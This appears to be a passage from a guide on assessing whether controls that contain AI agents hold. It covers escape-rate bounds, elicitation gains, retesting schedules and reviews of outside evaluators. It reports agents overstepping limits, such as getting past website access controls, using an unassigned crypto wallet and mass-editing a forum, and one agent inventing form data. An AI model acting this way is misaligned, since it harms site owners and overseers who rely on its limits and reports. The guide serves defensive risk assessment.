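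The firm should not take comfort from the last column. The test runs were alike because the testers used the same prompt, scaffold and model each time. The 1,000 real jobs will come from different people with different requests, and the vendor may change the model halfway through. An agent that keeps notes can also learn from its failures, so its later attempts are more likely to succeed. Unless the firm has evidence that real attempts will be as alike as the test runs, it should assume correlation when calculating the bound and independence when calculating the chance of a success. With a rate of 3.4% and 1,000 independent attempts, a success is practically certain.

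The firm also can't measure the correlation from a test with no successes, because all ten runs on each archive then fail whatever the correlation is. It has to use easier archives that the agent sometimes opens, and count how often all ten runs on the same archive agree. If it has no such data, the cautious choice is to count each archive as one trial.

Sometimes all the runs in a test are correlated. If every run lacked the same tool, the 300 failures count as one failure of that set-up, and no formula based on the number of runs will reveal the problem. The published intervals have the same limitation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's treatment of cheating changed the estimated horizon by more than the interval around its standard estimate would suggest.

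For a given budget, the firm will usually learn more from 300 different archives with one run each than from 30 archives with ten runs each, and still more if it splits the runs between two scaffolds. It can also limit how many attempts the agent gets. If the server shuts the agent out after three failed tries at the archive, *k* falls from 1,000 to 3, and meeting the 0.1% target takes about 9,000 clean, independent trials instead of 3 million.

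## Keeping the estimate current after deployment

The payroll firm's upper bound applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. Shutting the agent out after three failed tries limits how many chances it gets, but its odds of succeeding on each try can still rise. A new model from the vendor can make the agent better, and so can several changes that don't alter the weights.

### Gains without new weights

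*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It compares gains on different tests by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* and using a technique performs as well as a model trained with compute *C*′ without it, the technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is *C*′/*C*. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20.

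The table sets some of those results beside newer ones.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain, 2023 review | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst |
| Larger budget | Over 26 on a mathematics test, from picking the best of 100 answers | Ten times the tokens took models up to 59% further through AISI's simulated network |
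| New tools | Over 13 on a question-answering test, from web browsing | Mythos 5 rose from 59.0% to 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam |
| More agents | Not measured separately | A team scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, and a single agent 88.0% |
| Fine-tuning | About 5 on science and engineering tests | One model in the auditing games gained 10 points on hard science questions |

The 2023 figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, had little confidence in any single one, and could often calculate only a lower bound. Each gain also applies only to particular tasks. Today's leading models already reason step by step and use tools, so much of what the review covered is now built in, but the newer results suggest there is still plenty left to gain.

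Techniques can also build on each other. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data produced a gain of over 67 on mathematics tests. When researchers also had the model answer each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain on two such tests was over 2,000. A firm that tries each technique separately may miss the largest gain.

Users can find many of these gains without the vendor's help, as the researchers who built a better scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo did. In the 2023 review, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost about $50 million, 0.01% would be $5,000. Some of the other techniques took a lot of compute to run. The coding scaffold needed about 80 times as much compute per answer, and picking the best of 100 answers needed about 200 times as much. A token limit that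 the agent can't bypass therefore rules out some of these techniques, but it does little against fine-tuning.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and the developer can't take them back. For a firm running the model, a stranger's fine-tuned copy shows what the same weights can do after a little more work, even though it doesn't change the copy on the firm's server. An employee might also install the fine-tuned copy. The firm should therefore count published results from fine-tuned copies as results for its own model.

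### A margin for time

If the best systems' time horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will have grown by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*).

The table uses the doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, and METR's January estimate of 131 days for comparison.

| Months since the test | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
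| 6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 6.9 |

An agent with a 16-hour horizon in December would have a horizon of about 51 hours by June. The elapsed time is counted from the day of the test, even if the approval came weeks later.

These factors apply to the horizon, so the firm shouldn't multiply a success rate by them. On METR's curve, each doubling of the horizon adds the slope *b* to the logit of the success rate on a given task. After *m* months, the odds of success have grown by a factor of e^(*bm*/*d*). With a slope of 0.6, the factor is about 2.7 after six months, so a success rate of 1% rises to 2.7% and one of 9% rises to 21%.

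The same formula gives an expiry date for the approval. Suppose the firm wipes the agent's notes file after every job, measures a success rate of 9% on the dummy archives, and has set its threshold at 15%. The logit has to rise by 0.58 to reach 15%. At 0.6 per doubling, that takes just under one doubling, or about three and a half months. The firm needs to finish its next test early enough to install a better lock before then. It should also calculate the date from the top of the confidence interval instead of from 9%. If the top is already above 15%, the approval is invalid from the start.

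The doubling time may be out of date, especially if AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

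#### Moving services and frozen models

METR's trend compares successive models, most of which had new weights, so it suits a service that always moves to the vendor's latest model. A firm that keeps a single snapshot gets none of the gains from new training, so applying the same factor would overstate its agent's growth. After a year, the formula would put that agent's horizon at ten times its original length, although only its scaffold, tools and budget could have improved.

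A frozen model needs a different margin. One reasonable choice is the largest improvement that any change of scaffold or budget produced in the firm's own tests, added once rather than compounded monthly. The firm can then repeat the test every six months with the best methods available at the time. If the new methods produce no improvement in two consecutive tests, the firm has some reason to test less often.

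The formula has the opposite weakness for a service whose underlying model changes, because it spreads growth evenly over the months, while a new model brings its whole improvement on the day it arrives. No smooth curve would have predicted the jump on AISI's Zero Energy network. The time margin can help a firm schedule its next test, but it can't replace a test of the new model.

### When to test again

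An approval should have an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. The table gives a starting list.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model snapshot | The weights are different | Repeat the full test before switching |
| New tool or scaffold | Old routes get easier and new ones may open | Redo the list of routes and rerun the affected proxy tasks |
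| Wider permissions or a larger budget | The agent may no longer need the skill that the lock depends on | Redo the list of routes and recalculate the acceptable rate |
| A jump on the scheduled comparison test | Something changed without notice | Rerun the proxy tasks closest to their thresholds |
| A published technique | It may bring out more from the same weights | Add it to the scaffold and rerun the hardest tasks |
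| An incident elsewhere with the same model | The model got past a real barrier | Test it against a safe copy of a similar barrier |

A firm can usually control the timing of the first three events, so it should test before making the change. If the vendor allows it, the firm can keep the old snapshot in service until the new one passes. The other three happen without warning, so someone must be responsible for watching for them and have the authority to suspend the approval while the tests run.

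### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An ordinary firm that uses a model has no duties under the code, but several of its rules would suit one:

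- Developers must run "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these by time, computing budget, user access or what the model is able to reach.
- Their safety margins must allow for improvements after the assessment, for weak elicitation, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- They must list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold.
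- They must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

The rule about past accuracy is easy to copy. If the system scored higher than the firm had forecast on each of its last three retests, the firm should add the typical underestimate to its next forecast.

For full evaluations, the code requires elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out. The lighter tests don't have to meet that standard. An improvement on one of them is still informative, but a flat result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard to elicit the system's capabilities.

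OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety report. It won't update the report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example after releasing an updated model. These terms don't commit OpenAI to repeating the tests every six months, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that a model's abilities haven't changed without testing them.

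Most companies had promised less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Two of the criteria concern how long a test result lasts:

| Criterion | Best scores | Companies at 10% or below |
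|---|---|---|
| How often to test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Improvements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% each | 7 of 12 |

Anthropic was the only company to set test dates by both elapsed time and growth in compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Microsoft committed to testing again at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. On METR's current trend, the time horizon of the best systems grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months, so Microsoft's interval is long for a control with a narrow margin.

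The scores are a year old, and they measure what companies wrote down. A company may test more or less often than it promises. But someone relying on a vendor's assessment can't assume the vendor will repeat it, and should ask for the dates of the last test and the next one.

For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR argues that, for risks from a model's own misbehaviour, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, so a test tied to the release would come too late to inform the controls on that internal use.

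### What the firm's own logs show

The agent's daily work provides new evidence of its capability. If the agent opens something it shouldn't have been able to open, the payroll firm should raise its estimate at once. The firm can also learn from ordinary jobs. Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex project by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. The contributors were working with AI, so the figures don't show what an agent can do alone. The firm could have its agent's finished jobs estimated in the same way and watch whether the longest ones get longer.

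Logs can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. This works only when a user notices that something is wrong. Monitoring the agent directly is imperfect too. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

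A clean log is weak evidence that a control holds. The number of break-ins the firm should expect to see is

*n* × *a* × *r* × *q*,

where *n* is the number of jobs, *a* is the share of jobs in which the agent tries to open the archive, *r* is its success rate when it tries, and *q* is the chance that the firm notices a success. Suppose that the agent tries once in 1,000 jobs, succeeds 22.5% of the time, and the firm notices 80% of successes. Over 1,000 jobs, the expected number is 0.18, so there is about an 84% chance that the firm sees nothing, even though the lock fails in more than one attempt in five. The absence of incidents mostly reflects an absence of attempts.

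The logs can justify a lower estimate only when the agent was clearly trying. Suppose staff often ask it to recover files whose passwords they have lost, and those files have locks like the archive's. If it opens only 3 of 60 (5%), the dummy archives may have been too easy. The firm would still have to check that those jobs had the same scaffold, reasoning setting and budget as the tests. If their setup was weaker, the 5% describes the agent in ordinary use and is no reason to change the elicited figure.

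### Published incidents

Incidents at other organisations can show what a model does against barriers that nobody built as a test. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. In one, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. A firm whose control resembles either barrier should count the case as a model defeating that kind of control, at least until the firm has tested its own.

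This evidence arrives late. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI found the 26 June payment in September. If METR's trend held, the best systems' time horizon grew by more than half between those dates.

The number of published cases also depends on what companies choose to publish. After OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum, the company kept the incident to itself. It said the incident resembled cases it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Outside researchers found signs that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The EU code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and other serious harm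 within fifteen, but those reports go to the authorities, not the public. An incident without measurable harm may fall outside the rules (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from several companies, including 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping its bounds and deception. Nobody knows how many jobs these agents did, so neither METR's list nor OpenAI's gives a rate. A rise in the count might mean that agents have become more capable, more inclined to misbehave or more widely used, or only that companies are looking harder. OpenAI extended its monitoring after these incidents, so it may well find more cases even if its models get no worse.

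### METR's trials with software developers

Field trials can correct an estimate that rests too heavily on benchmarks. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), so high coding scores did not mean that the tools saved these developers time.

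METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR (2026) considers the second result unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably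 larger than it measured.

The missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most, and those tasks matter most for judging a control. Even a perfect trial would measure only the average effect on people's working time, but a tool that slows experts down on most tasks might still open the archive in minutes.

### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that falls between a benchmark and ordinary use. In an *open-world evaluation*, testers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and then read its logs closely. People may step in when a problem unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a crashed program, gets in the way.

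In the researchers' first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers spent about eight hours on set-up and did two dry runs. The agent then took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app, which Apple approved ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where its login details were.

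The logs showed things that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms. Without being asked, it had also found a cheaper way to work, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Most of that saving came from checking the status of the review, so the saving might be smaller on harder work. Still, a spending limit may allow an agent to do more work than the firm calculated when setting it. Apple approved the app even though it had a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with visible errors, which is relevant to anyone who relies on human review.

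An agent may succeed in such a trial well before the ability is common, but one success gives little idea of how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models or be repeated exactly, and that human help makes it hard to tell what the agent did alone. They told the agent that it was being tested because, they argue, a success proves the ability whether or not the agent knows. A single failure would prove little, since it is compatible with any success rate up to 95%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

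The payroll firm could run such a trial once or twice a year on a sealed copy of its server. It would give the agent a week, a generous budget and the goal of reading the payroll records, without suggesting a method. A staff member would restart crashed programs and record every intervention, and a monitor would watch the run as it happened. Kapoor and colleagues recommend live monitoring because they noticed the invented phone number only afterwards. If the agent reads the records by a route that isn't on the firm's list, the firm has to add that route and test it, even if the scores on the dummy archives were good.

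## Reaching a verdict and reviewing someone else's

Once an assessor has a success rate, an interval around it and an expiry date, somebody must decide whether the control can stay as it is. It helps to write down a decision rule before the results come in, because people under pressure to deploy will tend to read a long run of failed attempts as good news.

### The decision rule

The rule needs four numbers:

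- *r* is the highest success rate at which the control is still good enough.
- *U* is the upper 95% bound on how often the system succeeds when it tries, with the largest budget the deployment allows.
- *L* is the lower 95% bound on the same rate.
- *m* is the safety margin, a multiplier that covers weak elicitation and any improvement before the approval expires.

| Verdict | Condition | What follows |
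|---|---|---|
| Supported | *m* × *U* ≤ *r* | Rely on the control until the expiry date |
| Refuted | *L* > *r* | Stop relying on it now, and check whether it has already failed |
| Not shown | Neither of the above | Give the control no weight until better evidence arrives |

If the claim is about difficulty rather than a rate, *U*, *L* and *r* are levels on one graded test, and the margin is a number of levels to add to *U*.

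"Not shown" will be the most common verdict when *r* is small, and the one people are most likely to dispute. It doesn't mean the control is bad, and the organisation can leave it in place as long as its case for safety would still hold if the control did nothing.

### A coding agent in a contained environment

A software company wants a coding agent to run 10,000 sessions a year in a contained environment. An escape would be expensive but recoverable, so the company decides to tolerate one expected escape a year. That sets *r* at 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Whoever signs the approval should know that this still means a 63% chance of at least one escape during the year (1 − 1/*e*).

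The company writes its claim as "The environment is sufficient so long as the agent gets out in no more than 0.01% of sessions in which it tries." It uses the same model snapshot all year. A gateway outside the environment cuts each session off at 2 million tokens, and nothing carries over between sessions. The company can't fine-tune the model, so it sets *m* at 2 to allow for better prompts and scaffolds. That figure is a guess based on how much the scaffold changed scores on easier tasks.

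The vendor reports that the model solves 11% of a public set of hacking tasks on the first attempt. That is 1,100 times the tolerated rate, though low compared with the leading models' scores. The tasks have little to do with this environment, so the score can't settle the question either way, and the company has to run its own test.

Its testers build sealed copies of the environment, each slightly different, and put a harmless marker file outside each one. They tell the agent to read the marker by any means it can find. They pick the better of two scaffolds on separate practice copies, then make 600 runs at the deployed budget. The agent fails every time. They then make 600 runs with 20 million tokens each, and the agent succeeds in six. A reviewer reads all six logs and finds that none of the successes depended on a flaw unique to the copies.

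#### What the two results establish

With no successes in 600 runs, the 3/*n* bound puts *U* at 0.5%. The margin doubles that to 1%, a hundred times the limit. Even without the margin, 0.5% of 10,000 sessions would be 50 escapes a year. To get the bound down to 0.01%, the testers would need 30,000 runs with no successes, three times the number of sessions the agent will run in the year. With the margin, they would need 60,000.

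The first result doesn't refute the claim either, because *L* is zero. The true rate could be 0.01% or lower, although the test gives little reason to think so. Someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely would now see about a 6% chance that the rate is this low. Under the common alternative assumption, which favours very low rates, the chance is 27%.

One success among the 600 would have raised *L* to 0.0085%, slightly too low for a refutation. Two successes would have raised it to 0.059%, nearly six times the limit.

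The six successes at the larger budget imply a success rate of about 1%, with a lower bound of 0.44%. If a session could ever get 20 million tokens, the claim would be refuted, so the verdict depends on the gateway's token limit. The reviewer should check that neither the agent nor an employee in a hurry can raise the limit, and that nobody can restart a session with its notes intact.

The result at the larger budget also gives a rough idea of the success rate at the smaller one. If ten times the tokens helped only as much as ten separate attempts, a 1% rate at the larger budget would correspond to about 0.1% per ordinary session, or ten escapes a year. At that rate, there is a 55% chance of seeing no successes in 600 runs, so the clean result would be unsurprising. The ordinary rate could be lower if the agent builds on its earlier work during a long session, because extra tokens would then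 help more than fresh attempts. But for the claim to hold, the tenfold budget would have to have raised the success rate a hundredfold.

The verdict is "not shown".

#### The choices left

One possibility is to test the abilities separately. Suppose that an escape has two stages, and that testers can start the agent at the second. The chance of an escape is then

P(escape) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1).

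This multiplication is safe even if the two abilities are related, because the second term already accounts for the first stage. With 425 clean runs on each stage, the upper bounds would be about 0.7% each and their product 0.005%, which is low enough even after doubling. Since either bound could be wrong, confidence in the product is at least 90% instead of 95%. The company would have needed 850 runs in total instead of 60,000.

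The saving is real only if the second test starts from the position a successful agent would be in, with the notes and tokens it would have left. The logs from the larger budget show what that position looks like. In those logs, eight agents completed the first stage and six of them completed the second. The second stage therefore stops few of the agents that reach it, at least when they have plenty of tokens. Nearly all the protection comes from the first stage, so testing the stages separately doesn't help in this case.

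The company could instead restrict the deployment. With 100 sessions a year instead of 10,000, the tolerated rate rises to 1%, which equals *m* × *U*, so the test the company has already run would support the smaller deployment. Cutting the token budget would probably also reduce the real risk, but it wouldn't change the verdict quickly, because 600 clean runs at any budget give a bound of 0.5%. Removing a permission can help more. If a route depends on a tool the agent doesn't need, removing the tool closes the route, and the company no longer has to estimate how often the agent would succeed at it.

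It could also add a control that doesn't depend on the agent being unable to escape its environment. For example, it could run each session on a separate machine with no network connection and only the code for that job, then wipe the machine afterwards. An agent that escaped would find nothing there to damage. The finished code still has to leave the machine, and whoever runs it elsewhere needs a separate control with its own claim.

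For 10,000 sessions a year, the separate machines are the best choice. The company keeps the contained environment as a second layer but does not rely on it in the written case. If someone later proves that the environment holds, the company can reconsider whether the machines are worth their cost.

### Two published verdicts

Outside reviewers do reach verdicts like "not shown". In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and had found in its own earlier research that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

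METR was judging the argument, and a weak argument can have a true conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, from August, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even when a company presents several claims as one case, a reviewer should give each claim its own verdict, because a single overall grade would hide differences like this.

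### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer often has to start by turning a reassuring paragraph into testable claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies don't usually make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support. A customer's internal approval memo can also lack testable claims.

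These questions will expose most weak estimates:

1. *What rate or level would make the control insufficient, and who chose it?* If the answer appeared only after the test, the reviewer should ask what the company would have accepted beforehand.
2. *What enforces the limits that the estimate assumes?* In the coding case, the gateway is the difference between "not shown" and "refuted".
3. *Did the testers use the snapshot that is now running?*
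4. *Did anyone who did not design the control try to add to the list of routes?*
5. *What did the testers do to raise the score, and what made them stop?* "The deadline" is an honest answer, and it calls for a larger margin.
6. *How does the verdict change if refusals, crashes and cheating runs count the other way?* The reviewer can usually work this out from the raw counts.
7. *Which part of the upper estimate did the testers measure, and which part did they extrapolate?* Fitting a curve through two points involves a lot of extrapolation.
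8. *What result would have made the assessor say no?* If no possible result would have done so, the test added nothing.
9. *What could the assessor not see, and who could change the text?*
10. *When does the approval expire, and who can suspend it before then?*

The reviewer should ask for raw logs as well as answers. Reading ten randomly chosen failed runs will often reveal a broken tool or an exhausted budget within an hour. If the company refuses to share any logs, the reviewer has to record the estimate as unsupported.

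### What access allows

METR's assessments in 2026 involved very different amounts of access. To assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and used five tasks. That is enough time to discover that a model can do something new, but not to establish a very low rate. If the coding agent's sessions took two hours each and 100 ran at once, day and night, the testers could complete about 14,400 of the 30,000 runs the company needed in the twelve calendar days that ten business days usually span.

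METR described its evaluation of Opus 5.5 as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and adds that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, because a finding can be consistent with a claim without being able to contradict it. Anthropic's sentence therefore doesn't amount to outside confirmation.

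The date and version of the tested model matter too. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day of the release. But the observations date from 23 September and describe a snapshot that a later METR report calls "Model 3 Early". A customer would need to ask Anthropic how that snapshot differs from the product.

#### Company statements

Much of what an outside assessor knows comes from the developer. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and background on earlier models. It supplemented these with its own tests. OpenAI likewise gave METR written answers about GPT-5.6 Sol.

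Written assurances can provide information that no test can, and they let the assessor hold the company accountable if they turn out to be wrong. Their value depends on how specific they are. "We did not train on the test problems, and these two people checked on this date" is useful evidence, whereas "we are not aware of any problems" may only mean that nobody looked. If a verdict depends on an assurance that nobody outside the company has checked, the reviewer should write "supported, provided that this statement is true" and quote the statement.

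#### Control over the text

METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI had imposed the same approval requirement the previous November, when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

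For the Claude summaries, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Readers can't see what changed between the two versions. A reviewer working under these terms could ask for the right to publish a list of the changes, or at least to say whether any affected a conclusion.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though companies do give it access and tokens. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for future access may still hesitate to annoy it. METR has also assessed some models after their release without their developers' involvement, including several from DeepSeek. An assessor working that way has less information, but the company has no say over the report's text.

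#### Assessors inside the company

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

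METR had already spent some weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, which is evidence no one could gather through an API.

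Readers can check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

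That last point matters most to a reviewer. Readers could reasonably trust METR to get a simple count right, but where the hidden evidence calls for judgement, another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but Bot Mutiny reports that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Redaction doesn't have to be this extensive. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was able to say that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

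An embedded assessor's opinion deserves more weight than a vendor's announcement, because the assessor has seen more and has less commercial interest in the result. But a firm can't use that opinion as *U* in the decision rule unless the assessor also gives a rate, the test conditions and the number of runs. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The test in the coding case is repeatable, since a second team could run the sealed copies again and compare its count with the first.

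### Can tests show that an ability is absent?

A verdict of "supported" depends on an upper bound on the system's capability, and Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that tests can't provide one. If they are right without qualification, an assessor could only answer "refuted" or "not shown" when a control relies on the system being unable to do something.

Evaluators disagree in the same way about what they call "the evals gap", the distance between the tests that exist and the tests that high-stakes decisions need. Optimists think more people, money and time can close it, because evaluators can run simple experiments quickly and in parallel and still have plenty of obvious things to try. Sceptics reply that wanting good tests doesn't make them possible. They argue that showing a system will never do something, whatever techniques people invent later, would take a complete scientific understanding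 of such systems, which no amount of testing from the outside can provide.

The optimists' best answer is to give up the guarantee and make a forecast. Testers who have spent $1 million on elicitation would predict, with a range, what $10 million or $100 million would have achieved. They would act if the top of the range crossed the threshold, and would later compare their predictions with actual results. This works only if performance rises with effort in a regular way. Nobody yet knows whether it does, and if it doesn't, testers will need much wider margins. The coding company has zero successes at one budget and six at another, which is far too little data for a reliable curve.

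An assessor can strengthen such a forecast by adding a safety margin, training the model to draw out hidden ability, or limiting the claim to one deployment. How much these steps help depends on how capable the model is.

A margin requires a task that the model fails and that is clearly easier than the real barrier. In November 2025 such tasks were easy to find. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental step beyond earlier ones. By June 2026 such tasks had become harder to find. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound but could not get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before.

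METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on earlier trends, some information from Anthropic and the weaknesses it had observed, such as choosing poorly which measures of success to focus on. These reasons are sensible, but they are much weaker evidence than if the model had failed a test by a wide margin. METR said that a firmer bound from testing alone would require more hard tasks, and people have to build those tasks faster than models learn to solve them.

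Training depends on people who can demonstrate a task or recognise a good attempt, so it best supports a claim that the model can't do the task when people are still better at it than the model.

A claim limited to one deployment is easier to defend. The coding company needs to know only what its agent can do with 2 million tokens, in one environment, during one year, rather than what it could do with unlimited tokens and every technique that people will ever invent. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still applies, since the agent may find a method that no tester thought of, but far fewer methods are possible within those limits. The limits also keep working as the model improves, provided that the agent can't tamper with what enforces them. For example, an agent that gets better at breaking out of environments still can't run a session that the company never starts.

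So the reply succeeds for modest claims about weaker systems. If a small or old model fails at tasks far easier than the barrier, even after training, an assessor can reasonably call a control supported for a few months. It is hard to see what evidence an assessor could offer for a control that depends on the leading models of late 2026 lacking security skill, since two of them completed the Zero Energy network in every finished run. For those systems, assessors should start from "not shown", and an organisation should budget for controls that would still work if the model turned out to be much better than its tests suggest.
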